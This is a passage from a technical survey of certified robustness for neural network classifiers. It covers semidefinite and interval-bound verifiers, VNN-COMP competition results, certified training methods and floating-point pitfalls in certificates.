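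Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, avoided storing the matrix. Each gradient step on the multipliers requires only the eigenvector for the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos method approximates this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use therefore grows only in proportion to the number of activations.

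Approximating the eigenvector took about 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network, compared with five minutes for an exact calculation. An approximation is harmless during the search, but an error in the smallest eigenvalue could make the final bound invalid, so Dathathri and colleagues calculated that eigenvalue exactly before reporting a certificate.

The table gives certified accuracy (100% minus certified error) on 500 test images. "Interior point" refers to the original 2018 results, and the PGD column gives accuracy under attack.

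| Network | ε | PGD | New semidefinite solver | Interior point | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, semidefinite training | 0.1 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 80% | 39.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected, linear-bound training | 0.1 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 80% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected, PGD training | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 82% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, CNN-A, PGD training | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | – | 0.4% |
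| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, mixed training | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | too large | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, PGD training | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | too large | 2.2% |

CNN-A has about 10,000 activations and 200,000 parameters, and CNN-B has about 20,000 activations and two million parameters. On the adversarially trained MNIST network CNN-A, the linear program certified almost no images, while the semidefinite dual certified most of the images that withstood PGD. The linear program therefore failed on this network mainly because its relaxation was too loose to prove the network's robustness.

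The semidefinite relaxation gained less than one percentage point when the network had already been trained for linear bounds. It is most useful for networks trained without certification in mind.

The figures are higher than in 2018 partly because the pre-activation bounds were better. The new solver and the interior-point solver solve the same relaxation, and the new solver's bounds were slightly worse on a small sample with matching settings. But the 2020 experiments used CROWN instead of interval arithmetic to compute the initial pre-activation bounds, which nearly closed the gap to PGD on the three fully connected networks in the table.

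Running time remained high, at up to 15 minutes per problem on a fully connected network and three hours on a convolutional one, using one GPU, though most problems finished sooner. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack also grew with network size, from 13.4 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A to 31.2 on CNN-B. It grew further in early experiments with still larger networks, so saving memory was not enough to make large networks certifiable.

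Despite these drawbacks, the semidefinite dual can be worthwhile if the property is itself quadratic. Dathathri and colleagues checked a variational autoencoder's decoder, which reconstructs an image from a short code. The property required the squared distance between the original image and the reconstruction to stay below a limit when the code changed slightly. Linear methods have to relax this distance as well as the ReLUs. The semidefinite dual certified half of the samples at a perturbation about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

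SDP-CROWN (2025) brings part of this advantage into ordinary bound propagation for Euclidean balls, where separate ranges are especially loose. In $n$ dimensions, a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ allows each coordinate to change by $r$, but the sum of the changes is at most $r\sqrt{n}$. Separate ranges would allow $rn$, which is 100 times as much for 10,000 coordinates. SDP-CROWN derives a linear bound from a semidefinite program that keeps the coordinates linked, so it can use the usual backward pass instead of a large matrix. This particular improvement does not arise for an ε-ball, because its input coordinates vary independently.

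For ε-balls, branch and bound is now faster than semidefinite methods, even on adversarially trained networks. Davis and colleagues include networks named CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv, the names used in the semidefinite experiments for the last two rows of the table. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN resolved 83 of 200 queries on the first and 93 of 200 on the second, taking an average of 6 and 9 seconds per resolved query. The images and hardware differed between the two sets of experiments, so the counts do not show which bound is tighter, but a newer GPU alone cannot explain the difference in running time.

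### Results of the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares complete and incomplete verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025, and the organisers scored seven after one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had nine. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150 points, and an undecided question earned none. The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, so the highest possible total in the regular track was 1,600.

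| Tool | Score | Questions answered | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 |

A counterexample counts towards these scores only if it works exactly on the organisers' computers. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points, so it had the best result on every regular benchmark. SobolBox relies on sampling and cannot guarantee its bounds, so the properties it is listed as having proved are not certified in the sense used here. NNV gave fewer answers than nnenum but scored higher, because each benchmark counts equally and NNV entered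 15 of them, while nnenum entered 11.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bounds inside branch and bound. α,β-CROWN combines nearly all the linear-relaxation techniques described above: optimised slopes, β multipliers, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS cuts, and clipping. For small networks, it can also compute tight pre-activation bounds and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. NeuralSAT adds clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records why a combination of choices failed so that the search does not repeat it.

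α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which had 11 teams, 13 ranked tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth. Second place went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had built over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines optimised slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver and several older techniques.

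Konstantin Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It finished ninth, ahead of four other tools, without splitting neurons or adding cuts. This may be partly because it attempted every benchmark, but a single dual bound with good slopes is evidently enough to decide many instances.

### How large a network can be certified

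The competition's image benchmarks include residual networks, in which shortcuts carry values past some layers. The networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, have 17 or 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The network for TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, has 3.6 million parameters.

Davis and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN with lookahead, limited to six minutes per question, answered 112 of 200 questions on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 130 of 200 on TinyImageNet. Branch and bound produced 90 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 117 on TinyImageNet. They say their CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, which differs from the competition's figures for benchmarks of the same names.

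These counts are not certified accuracies, because the benchmark's designers removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. The remaining images are harder than average, and some have known adversarial examples. The networks were also trained with CROWN bounds, so the results do not show that a verifier could do as well on an ordinary network of the same size.

The largest image classifier in the competition is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Some of its 18 questions allow only one pixel to change, and others allow all of them to change. Answering a one-pixel question proves something about a very large network, but the proof covers a far smaller set of inputs than an ε-ball does.

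Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty in any case. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of the six certifiably trained networks in his 2026 benchmark. Four of the results were:

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
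| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy. But if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. Because the verifier ran out of time on some images, these results don't show which network is more robust.

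## Training a network so that it can be certified

Better verifiers are of limited help when a network's weights make every proof hard. On Wong and Kolter's ordinarily trained MNIST network, the dual bound certified none of the test images at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter therefore trained a second network to minimise the bound. Later methods also minimise a bound during training and differ mainly in which bound they use.

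### Minimising the dual loss bound

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the training inputs. Wong and Kolter replace each of these losses with its upper bound over the ε-ball. For $N$ training inputs the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y_n} e^{-J_j(x_n;\,\theta)}\Big),$$

where θ stands for all the weights and constants of the network. A low value means large certified margins on the training inputs. Test inputs still need their own certificates.

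The dual network consists of matrix products, absolute values and divisions, which standard software can differentiate. The pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$ also depend on the weights, so the gradient has to pass through them too. Suppose that the constant $t$ in $h_2$ of network B is trainable and falls from 0 to −0.2 while $b$ stays at 2.1. The range of $h_2$ moves from [−1.5, 2.5] to [−1.7, 2.3], and the slope of its upper line falls from 0.625 to 0.575. $J$ rises from −0.0875 to 0.0125, so the network now has a certificate. With $l$ and $u$ frozen at their old values, the formula would give 0.0375, but this is not guaranteed to be a valid bound, because $h_2$ can now fall below the frozen $l$, where the old upper line is below the ReLU.

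For some random initial weights, Wong and Kolter's MNIST network failed to converge at ε = 0.1. All of those runs converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 in equal steps over the first 50 of 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Training at ε = 0.1 probably failed because the bounds are very loose at first. If all nine $J_j$ are −5, the loss bound is 7.2, while a network that gives ten equal scores to every input has a loss of $\log 10 = 2.3$. The quickest way to lower the bound is then to shrink the weights until the output hardly depends on the input, and training can get stuck there. A smaller ε keeps the early bounds tight enough for the network to learn the digits before ε grows.

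The 100 epochs took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### How the ℓ1 term removes weights

The term $\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ in $J$ penalises the network for depending on its input. A linear classifier with two classes shows the effect most plainly. Let $\mu_i$ be the average value of input coordinate $i$ over the training set, with the sign reversed for inputs of the second class. Apart from the constant, the average worst-case margin is

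$$\sum_i \left( w_i \mu_i - \varepsilon |w_i| \right).$$

If $|\mu_i|$ is below ε, any non-zero weight on that coordinate lowers the sum, so the best weight is zero, even though the coordinate may be useful on clean data. With 784 pixels, each with $\mu_i = 0.05$ and weight 1, the average clean margin is 39.2, but an attacker with ε = 0.1 can subtract 78.4. A robust classifier has to ignore these pixels, even if together they would separate the classes almost perfectly.

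The bound is exact for a linear classifier, so the lost clean accuracy comes from the robustness requirement itself. A deep network loses more, because its bound also penalizes combinations of activations that no input can produce. The penalty $\varepsilon|w|$ also pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, because its slope does not shrink near zero as that of a squared penalty does.

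Wong and Kolter saw this result in their MNIST network. The filters (the small weight patterns that the network slides across the image) were highly sparse in both convolutional layers, and some contained only zeros.

A follow-up paper by Wong, Kolter and two others, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reports the same effect in larger networks, which are so over-regularised that much of their capacity goes unused. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the small network had a clean error of 72.24%, while one with about ten times as many hidden units had a clean error of 80.56%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error of 90%.

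### Dual layers for other architectures

Wong and Kolter's original derivation works only for networks in which each layer feeds just the next one. Many image classifiers are residual networks, which have skip connections that add a layer's output to that of a later layer. The 2018 follow-up handles these networks by giving every operation its own dual layer, with a rule for passing coefficients backward and a term to add to the bound.

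For a linear layer the rule is multiplication by $W^\top$, and the added term comes from the constants. For a ReLU the rule and the term are the ones already derived from the triangle. A skip connection needs only addition. If an output $z$ enters a linear layer $W$ and also goes directly to a later sum, it appears twice in the expression for the margin, and its total coefficient is

$$W^\top \nu + \nu',$$

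where $\nu$ comes back through the linear layer and $\nu'$ through the skip. The dual network therefore has the same skip connections, running in the opposite direction. Neither linear layers nor skips add any looseness. A program can assemble the dual of a whole network from these parts, much as it assembles derivatives in ordinary training.

Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each layer's values, becomes a linear layer once its statistics are fixed. But it centres the values near zero, where ReLUs are unstable. Wong and colleagues found that batch normalisation could help training converge while making the bound worse.

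### Random projections

The larger obstacle was the amount of computation the ℓ1 norms required. Computing the pre-activation bounds exactly takes one pass per input dimension and one per unstable neuron, so the total grows with the square of the number of hidden units. The follow-up replaces these passes with a fixed number of random ones.

The method uses the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If $R_1, R_2, \dots$ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then for any vector $v$ the sum

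$$v_1 R_1 + v_2 R_2 + \cdots$$

has the same distribution as $\|v\|_1 R$, where $R$ is a single standard Cauchy number. The median of $|R|$ is 1, so the median absolute value of the sum is exactly $\|v\|_1$. For $v = (3, -4)$, half of all draws of $|3R_1 - 4R_2|$ fall below 7, the ℓ1 norm. (Normally distributed numbers would give a spread of 5, the Euclidean norm, which is what a Euclidean ball requires.) An average would not work, because a Cauchy variable has no finite mean.

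With the fixed slope $u/(u-l)$, the dual network is linear, so the sums are easy to produce:

1. Draw $r$ random vectors, with one Cauchy number for each input coordinate.
2. Send these vectors through the network in place of the identity matrix, which gives $r$ random sums for every neuron in the next layer.
3. For each neuron, take the median of the absolute values as the estimate of its ℓ1 norm.

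The terms for unstable neurons contain positive parts instead of absolute values, which can be rewritten using $[v]_+ = (|v| + v)/2$. One ordinary pass computes the sum of $v$, and the same median method estimates the sum of $|v|$. With $r$ fixed, the total computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units.

In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of GPU memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while random projections handled 4.2 million in about a second. On MNIST, training with 10 projections gave test errors comparable to exact training, took less than a minute per epoch and used under 700 MB of memory. Most of the experiments used 50 projections. The small MNIST network had a higher certified error with projections (4.99%) than with exact training (4.48%).

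A median of random draws can be too low, so the estimate is no longer a guaranteed bound. This does no harm in training, which needs only a useful gradient. For the final certificates, one computes the norms exactly, which takes less memory than it would in training because there are no gradients to store. Where even that is impractical, the paper offers a certificate that holds with high probability. For Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, this requires all 6,572 estimates to be high enough. To reach 99% confidence, one takes the largest of ten estimates for each norm, each from 200 projections, and enlarges it by about 28%.

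### Cascades

To recover some of the lost capacity, Wong and colleagues trained several networks in sequence. The first trains on all the data, and each later network trains only on the examples that no earlier network certified. At test time, the input goes to each network in turn, and the first one to certify its own prediction gives the answer.

The table shows the clean and certified errors for single networks and for the cascades.

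| Dataset, ε | Network | Single: clean | Single: certified | Cascade: clean | Cascade: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% | 3.13% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% | 3.18% | 3.42% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 14.87% | 43.10% | 33.64% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual | 31.72% | 46.11% | 35.93% | 36.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.77% | 70.95% |

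The best single MNIST network was the large one, at 3.67%, but the best cascade used small networks and reached 3.13%. Clean error usually rises in a cascade, more than doubling on MNIST at both radii, because later networks receive only the examples that the earlier ones could not certify.

The cascade figures are weaker than they look, because a certificate for one network does not cover the choice between networks. Suppose that the input is a single number, ε = 1 and the true class is $y$. Network 1 predicts $a$ above zero and $y$ below it, and network 2 always predicts $y$. At $x = 0.5$, the input is too close to network 1's boundary for a certificate, so the cascade uses network 2, which predicts $y$ with a certificate. If an attacker moves the input to 1.5, its distance from network 1's boundary is greater than ε, so network 1 certifies $a$ and the cascade gives the wrong answer.

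Checking that every earlier network predicts $y$ at the original input, even without a certificate, would close this gap. If network 1 certifies the attacked input for class $a$, the original input lies in the certified ball, so network 1 also predicts $a$ there. The check ensures that $a$ is $y$, and the same argument applies to the other earlier networks, so the attack fails. Without this check, 3.13% and 36.41% are not upper bounds on the cascades' true robust errors. The figures for single networks are unaffected.

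### Training on interval bounds

Interval arithmetic seemed an unlikely rival to the dual bound, since its bounds on a random network with four hidden layers were about 600 times too wide. Yet Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, obtained better networks by training on it. Their loss is

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}},$$

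where $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss at the worst scores that the intervals allow. They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target. Experiments without the gradual rise of ε showed that it was necessary.

They also combine the last layer with the subtraction that computes the margin. Suppose that two scores are $z + 1$ and $z$, with $z$ between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives the intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2], which allow a margin as low as 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting the two scores' weights before computing the bound cancels $z$ and gives the true margin, 1.

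On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with the dual bound and 50 projections. The next table compares the errors of the resulting networks. A mixed-integer solver with a ten-minute limit per image, backed up by a linear program, produced the certified errors. A dash means no useful bound was available within the time limit.

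| Dataset, ε | Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 0.59% | 1.34% | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Dual bound | 1.08% | 2.89% | 3.01% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Intervals | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 0.70% | 3.73% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Dual bound | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Intervals | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 15.54% | 42.01% | – |
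| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Dual bound | 36.01% | 45.11% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Dual bound | 71.03% | 78.14% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |

Intervals have their largest advantage at large ε. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the two methods tie in this comparison, and the residual network from the follow-up paper did better than either, at 46.11%. The comparison is not quite even, because Gowal and colleagues could not train their largest network with the dual method, and on MNIST they trained the interval networks with a larger ε than they tested.

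Interval bounds can work this well because training adapts the network to them. Interval arithmetic loses precision when large contributions of opposite sign cancel, so training on it favours weights that rely less on such cancellation. On the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, intervals alone gave a certified error of 68.44%, only slightly above the solver's 67.96%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where intervals gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%.

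Because the method needs little computation, it also allowed larger experiments. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. With 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, the certified error was 93.87% and the clean error was 84.04%, compared with a clean error of 48.84% under ordinary training. These were the first certificates at this scale, but the classifier's high error left it with little practical use.

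### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Network size cannot explain the whole advantage of intervals, because Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the same pattern when they trained the same architectures with five relaxations. They measured each relaxation's tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. The two accuracy columns below show certified accuracy after training with each relaxation, on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

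| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Low |
| CROWN with interval pre-activation bounds | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | High |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | High |

The hBox relaxation uses intervals for unstable neurons and keeps the exact linear equations for everything else. It is provably tighter than plain intervals on every network, yet its accuracy is lower. The weights that certify the most inputs under intervals would certify at least the same inputs under hBox, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox. Gradient descent must be failing to find good weights for the tighter relaxation.

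Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ with one trainable constant $w$. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1. The relaxations give different bounds:

- Intervals give 1 throughout.
- CROWN gives 1 when $w \le 0$, because its rule then picks the lower line with slope 0. Just above zero the rule switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to $w$, which is nearly 0.
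- Wong and Kolter's slope gives $(1 + w^2)/2$, which has no jump.

The gradients on either side of CROWN's jump do not indicate that the jump is there. A large network may have such a jump wherever a neuron's range is symmetric about zero.

The other proposed cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Even with one neuron, Wong and Kolter's bound is a curve, and its slope is zero at $w = 0$, where the bound is at its worst. Adding layers makes the bound much more complicated. If the first layer's weights are shifted along a line, the interval bounds are piecewise linear in the size of the shift, while Wong and Kolter's bounds are ratios of polynomials. In the worst case, the degree of these polynomials reaches 60,000 in a network with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets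 stuck.

A more controlled experiment supports the first explanation. Jovanović and colleagues artificially loosened the intervals, either smoothly or with added jumps. At one setting, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% with the smooth version but 57.0% with a version that had many jumps, even though the bounds with jumps were strictly tighter. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, so a little discontinuity can be worth accepting for tighter bounds. Looseness also reduced certified accuracy, which fell to 13.4% when they loosened the smooth intervals further.

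The evidence for sensitivity comes more from the pattern across the five relaxations. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often worsened another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much each property contributes in a given setting. Training schemes that combine CROWN bounds with intervals sometimes beat intervals alone, so the paradox applies to training with a single relaxation.

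### Mixing attacks with bounds

Interval training avoids these optimisation problems but still greatly reduces clean accuracy. Its loss is higher than the true worst-case loss, while the loss that an attack finds may be lower. Several newer methods train on a loss between the interval loss and the attack loss.

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a small box around the point it finds. In network B, if the attack searches a ball of radius 0.8 and the box has radius 0.2, the box stays inside the original ball. The attack can reach (1, −0.8), one of the points in its search ball where the network's output is lowest. In the box around it, $h_1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.6 and $h_2$ between 1.4 and 2.2, so the interval bound is 0 − 2.2 + 2.1 = −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.744. Interval bounds over the whole original ball give a loss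 of 0.913, and the true worst-case loss is 0.644.

MTL-IBP keeps the full ball and takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. This is Gowal and colleagues' formula with the attack loss in place of the clean loss. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and EXP-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses. If PGD finds the worst point of network B and both parts have equal weight, the three methods give losses of 0.779, 0.771 and 0.767, respectively. Changing the weight moves training gradually between pure attack training and pure interval training.

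None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst point and SABR's box may not contain it. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to certify it after training. Plain interval bounds often fail to certify such networks, because training no longer forces these bounds to be tight over the full ball. The methods therefore depend on branch and bound to compute tighter bounds at test time.

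The newest variants add distillation, where a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher. The CC-Dist method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses teachers trained to resist attacks. Its gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet are comparable to the best earlier improvements, but it takes noticeably more computation in training or verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests a similar method, AD-CERT, with a seven-layer convolutional network as both teacher and student, a modest size that is still usual for tests.

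### Certified accuracy since 2018

To give a sense of the current level, the table compares three of the certifiably trained networks in Konstantin Kaulen's 2026 benchmark with single networks from 2018.

| Setting | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2018 | 68.28% | 53.89% | Dual bound |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | α,β-CROWN |
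| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2018 | 49.49% | 32.04% | Mixed-integer solver |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% | α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2026 | 41.89% | 28.35% | α,β-CROWN |

Certified accuracy has risen by 12 percentage points at 2/255 but by only about 3.5 points at 8/255. Part of the gain at 2/255 comes from the stronger verifier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison of recent ReLU methods because Lipschitz-based methods have long had the best results in that setting.

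Those methods design the network so that its scores can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. In an ℓ∞-distance network, for example, each neuron outputs the largest coordinate difference between its input and a stored vector. If no coordinate of the network's input moves by more than ε, no neuron's output does either, in any layer. Each score therefore changes by at most ε, and a margin above 2ε certifies the prediction. This basic check needs no relaxation, although Jovanović and colleagues note that these networks have their own optimisation difficulties.

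### Comparison with PGD-trained networks

PGD training usually gives better clean accuracy and better results against attacks. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, the PGD-trained networks had lower PGD errors than the interval-trained ones in three of the four settings. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the result was due more to their choice of networks than to PGD training. Under 20 steps of PGD, their large interval-trained network had an error of 60.1%, while the best known PGD-trained network of the time had 52.96%.

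The gap is now much wider. At 8/255, the strongest CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, roughly twice the certified accuracy of Kaulen's network. But the RobustBench network is far larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images, so the training method accounts for only part of the difference.

PGD training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds but does not directly stabilise neurons, so certificates for such networks are hard to obtain. Gowal and colleagues describe a remedy from Xiao and colleagues that penalises unstable ReLUs during training and uses a mixed-integer solver to compute the certificates. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this method gave a PGD error of 7.95% and a certified error of 19.32%.

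Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained network has a certified error of 8.05% in the same setting. Their PGD-trained network has a PGD error of 3.73%, so it is the more robust of the two if the attack missed few vulnerable inputs. But its true robust error could be far above 8.05%, because the solver found no useful upper bound for it.

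## Checking a certificate before relying on it

Certified error is an upper bound on the true robust error only if every certificate is valid for the network that people run. Rounding errors and software bugs can produce false certificates, and a careless report can make a valid certificate look stronger than it is.

### Rounding in the network

The dual bound is a theorem about real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision (32 bits) and about 16 in double precision (64 bits). Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, while computing $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1.

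Such errors are usually tiny compared with a margin, but they grow with the size of the numbers inside the network. Suppose an extra layer in network B adds 40 million to both hidden outputs before the output layer subtracts one from the other. In real arithmetic the constants cancel, and the minimum margin is still 0.1. But single-precision numbers near 40 million are 4 apart. At the input (1.5, −1), where the hidden outputs were 0.5 and 2.5, the shifted outputs round to 40,000,000 and 40,000,004, and the computed margin is −4 + 2.1 = −1.9. The certificate is correct for the network in real arithmetic, but the program misclassifies the input. At the centre of the ball, both outputs round to the same number and the margin is still 2.1, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

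Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for failures of this kind in networks they had trained with PGD. They took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that MIPVerify, an exact verifier, had certified. They changed each image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the ball around it for misclassified points under five implementations of the network. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. This rate does not apply to ordinary test images, because the images searched were only just certifiable.

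Looser verifiers are somewhat protected from issuing false certificates, though not by design. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the brightness-adjusted ones, so it issued no false certificates for the adjusted images. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN fail by designing the network themselves.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same pattern for certificates that compare the margin with the fastest rate at which it can change over a Euclidean ball. On three normally trained networks, the search found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none at the usual radii. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the real-arithmetic certificates barely changed. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy,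 but the search now refuted 24 certificates on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images). Because the search is incomplete, the true counts may be higher.

Rounding is therefore a small risk if the user trained the network normally, but a serious one if the network came from an untrusted source.

### The same weights on different machines

Even a careful analysis of rounding can fail if the network runs on different hardware. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, sometimes from one run to the next, and this can change the rounded sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes a verifier that correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic from one that bounds every output the deployed network can produce.

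To test the difference, they modified an MNIST network from Wong and Kolter's work so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of additions. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. They tried ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. All ten missed the dependence on precision and the hardest of three dependences on order. That last dependence did not appear in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it shows a gap in the verifiers but does not demonstrate a failure in use.

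### Outward rounding and safety margins

Outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, keeps the certifier's own calculation valid. It also covers the network's rounding if the certifier uses the network's precision and order of operations, as Szász and colleagues prove for interval arithmetic. If that order is unknown or varies, outward rounding is not guaranteed to cover the network's rounding.

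Few tools attempt this. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness in their entry for the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. LeCates and Wu (2026) state in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the guarantees of their α-CROWN program, like those of other leading tools, hold only "modulo floating-point rounding".

A safety margin handles the network's rounding separately. If rounding provably changes the network's margin by at most δ anywhere in the ball, a real-arithmetic bound $J > \delta$ is enough for a certificate. In the altered network B, the error at (1.5, −1) is 2, so a bound of 0.1 is not enough. Murray's certifier applies this rule and can also run the network in double precision to measure part of the error, which gives a smaller δ. The table shows the share of test inputs it certified for networks running in single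 precision.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case δ | δ with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

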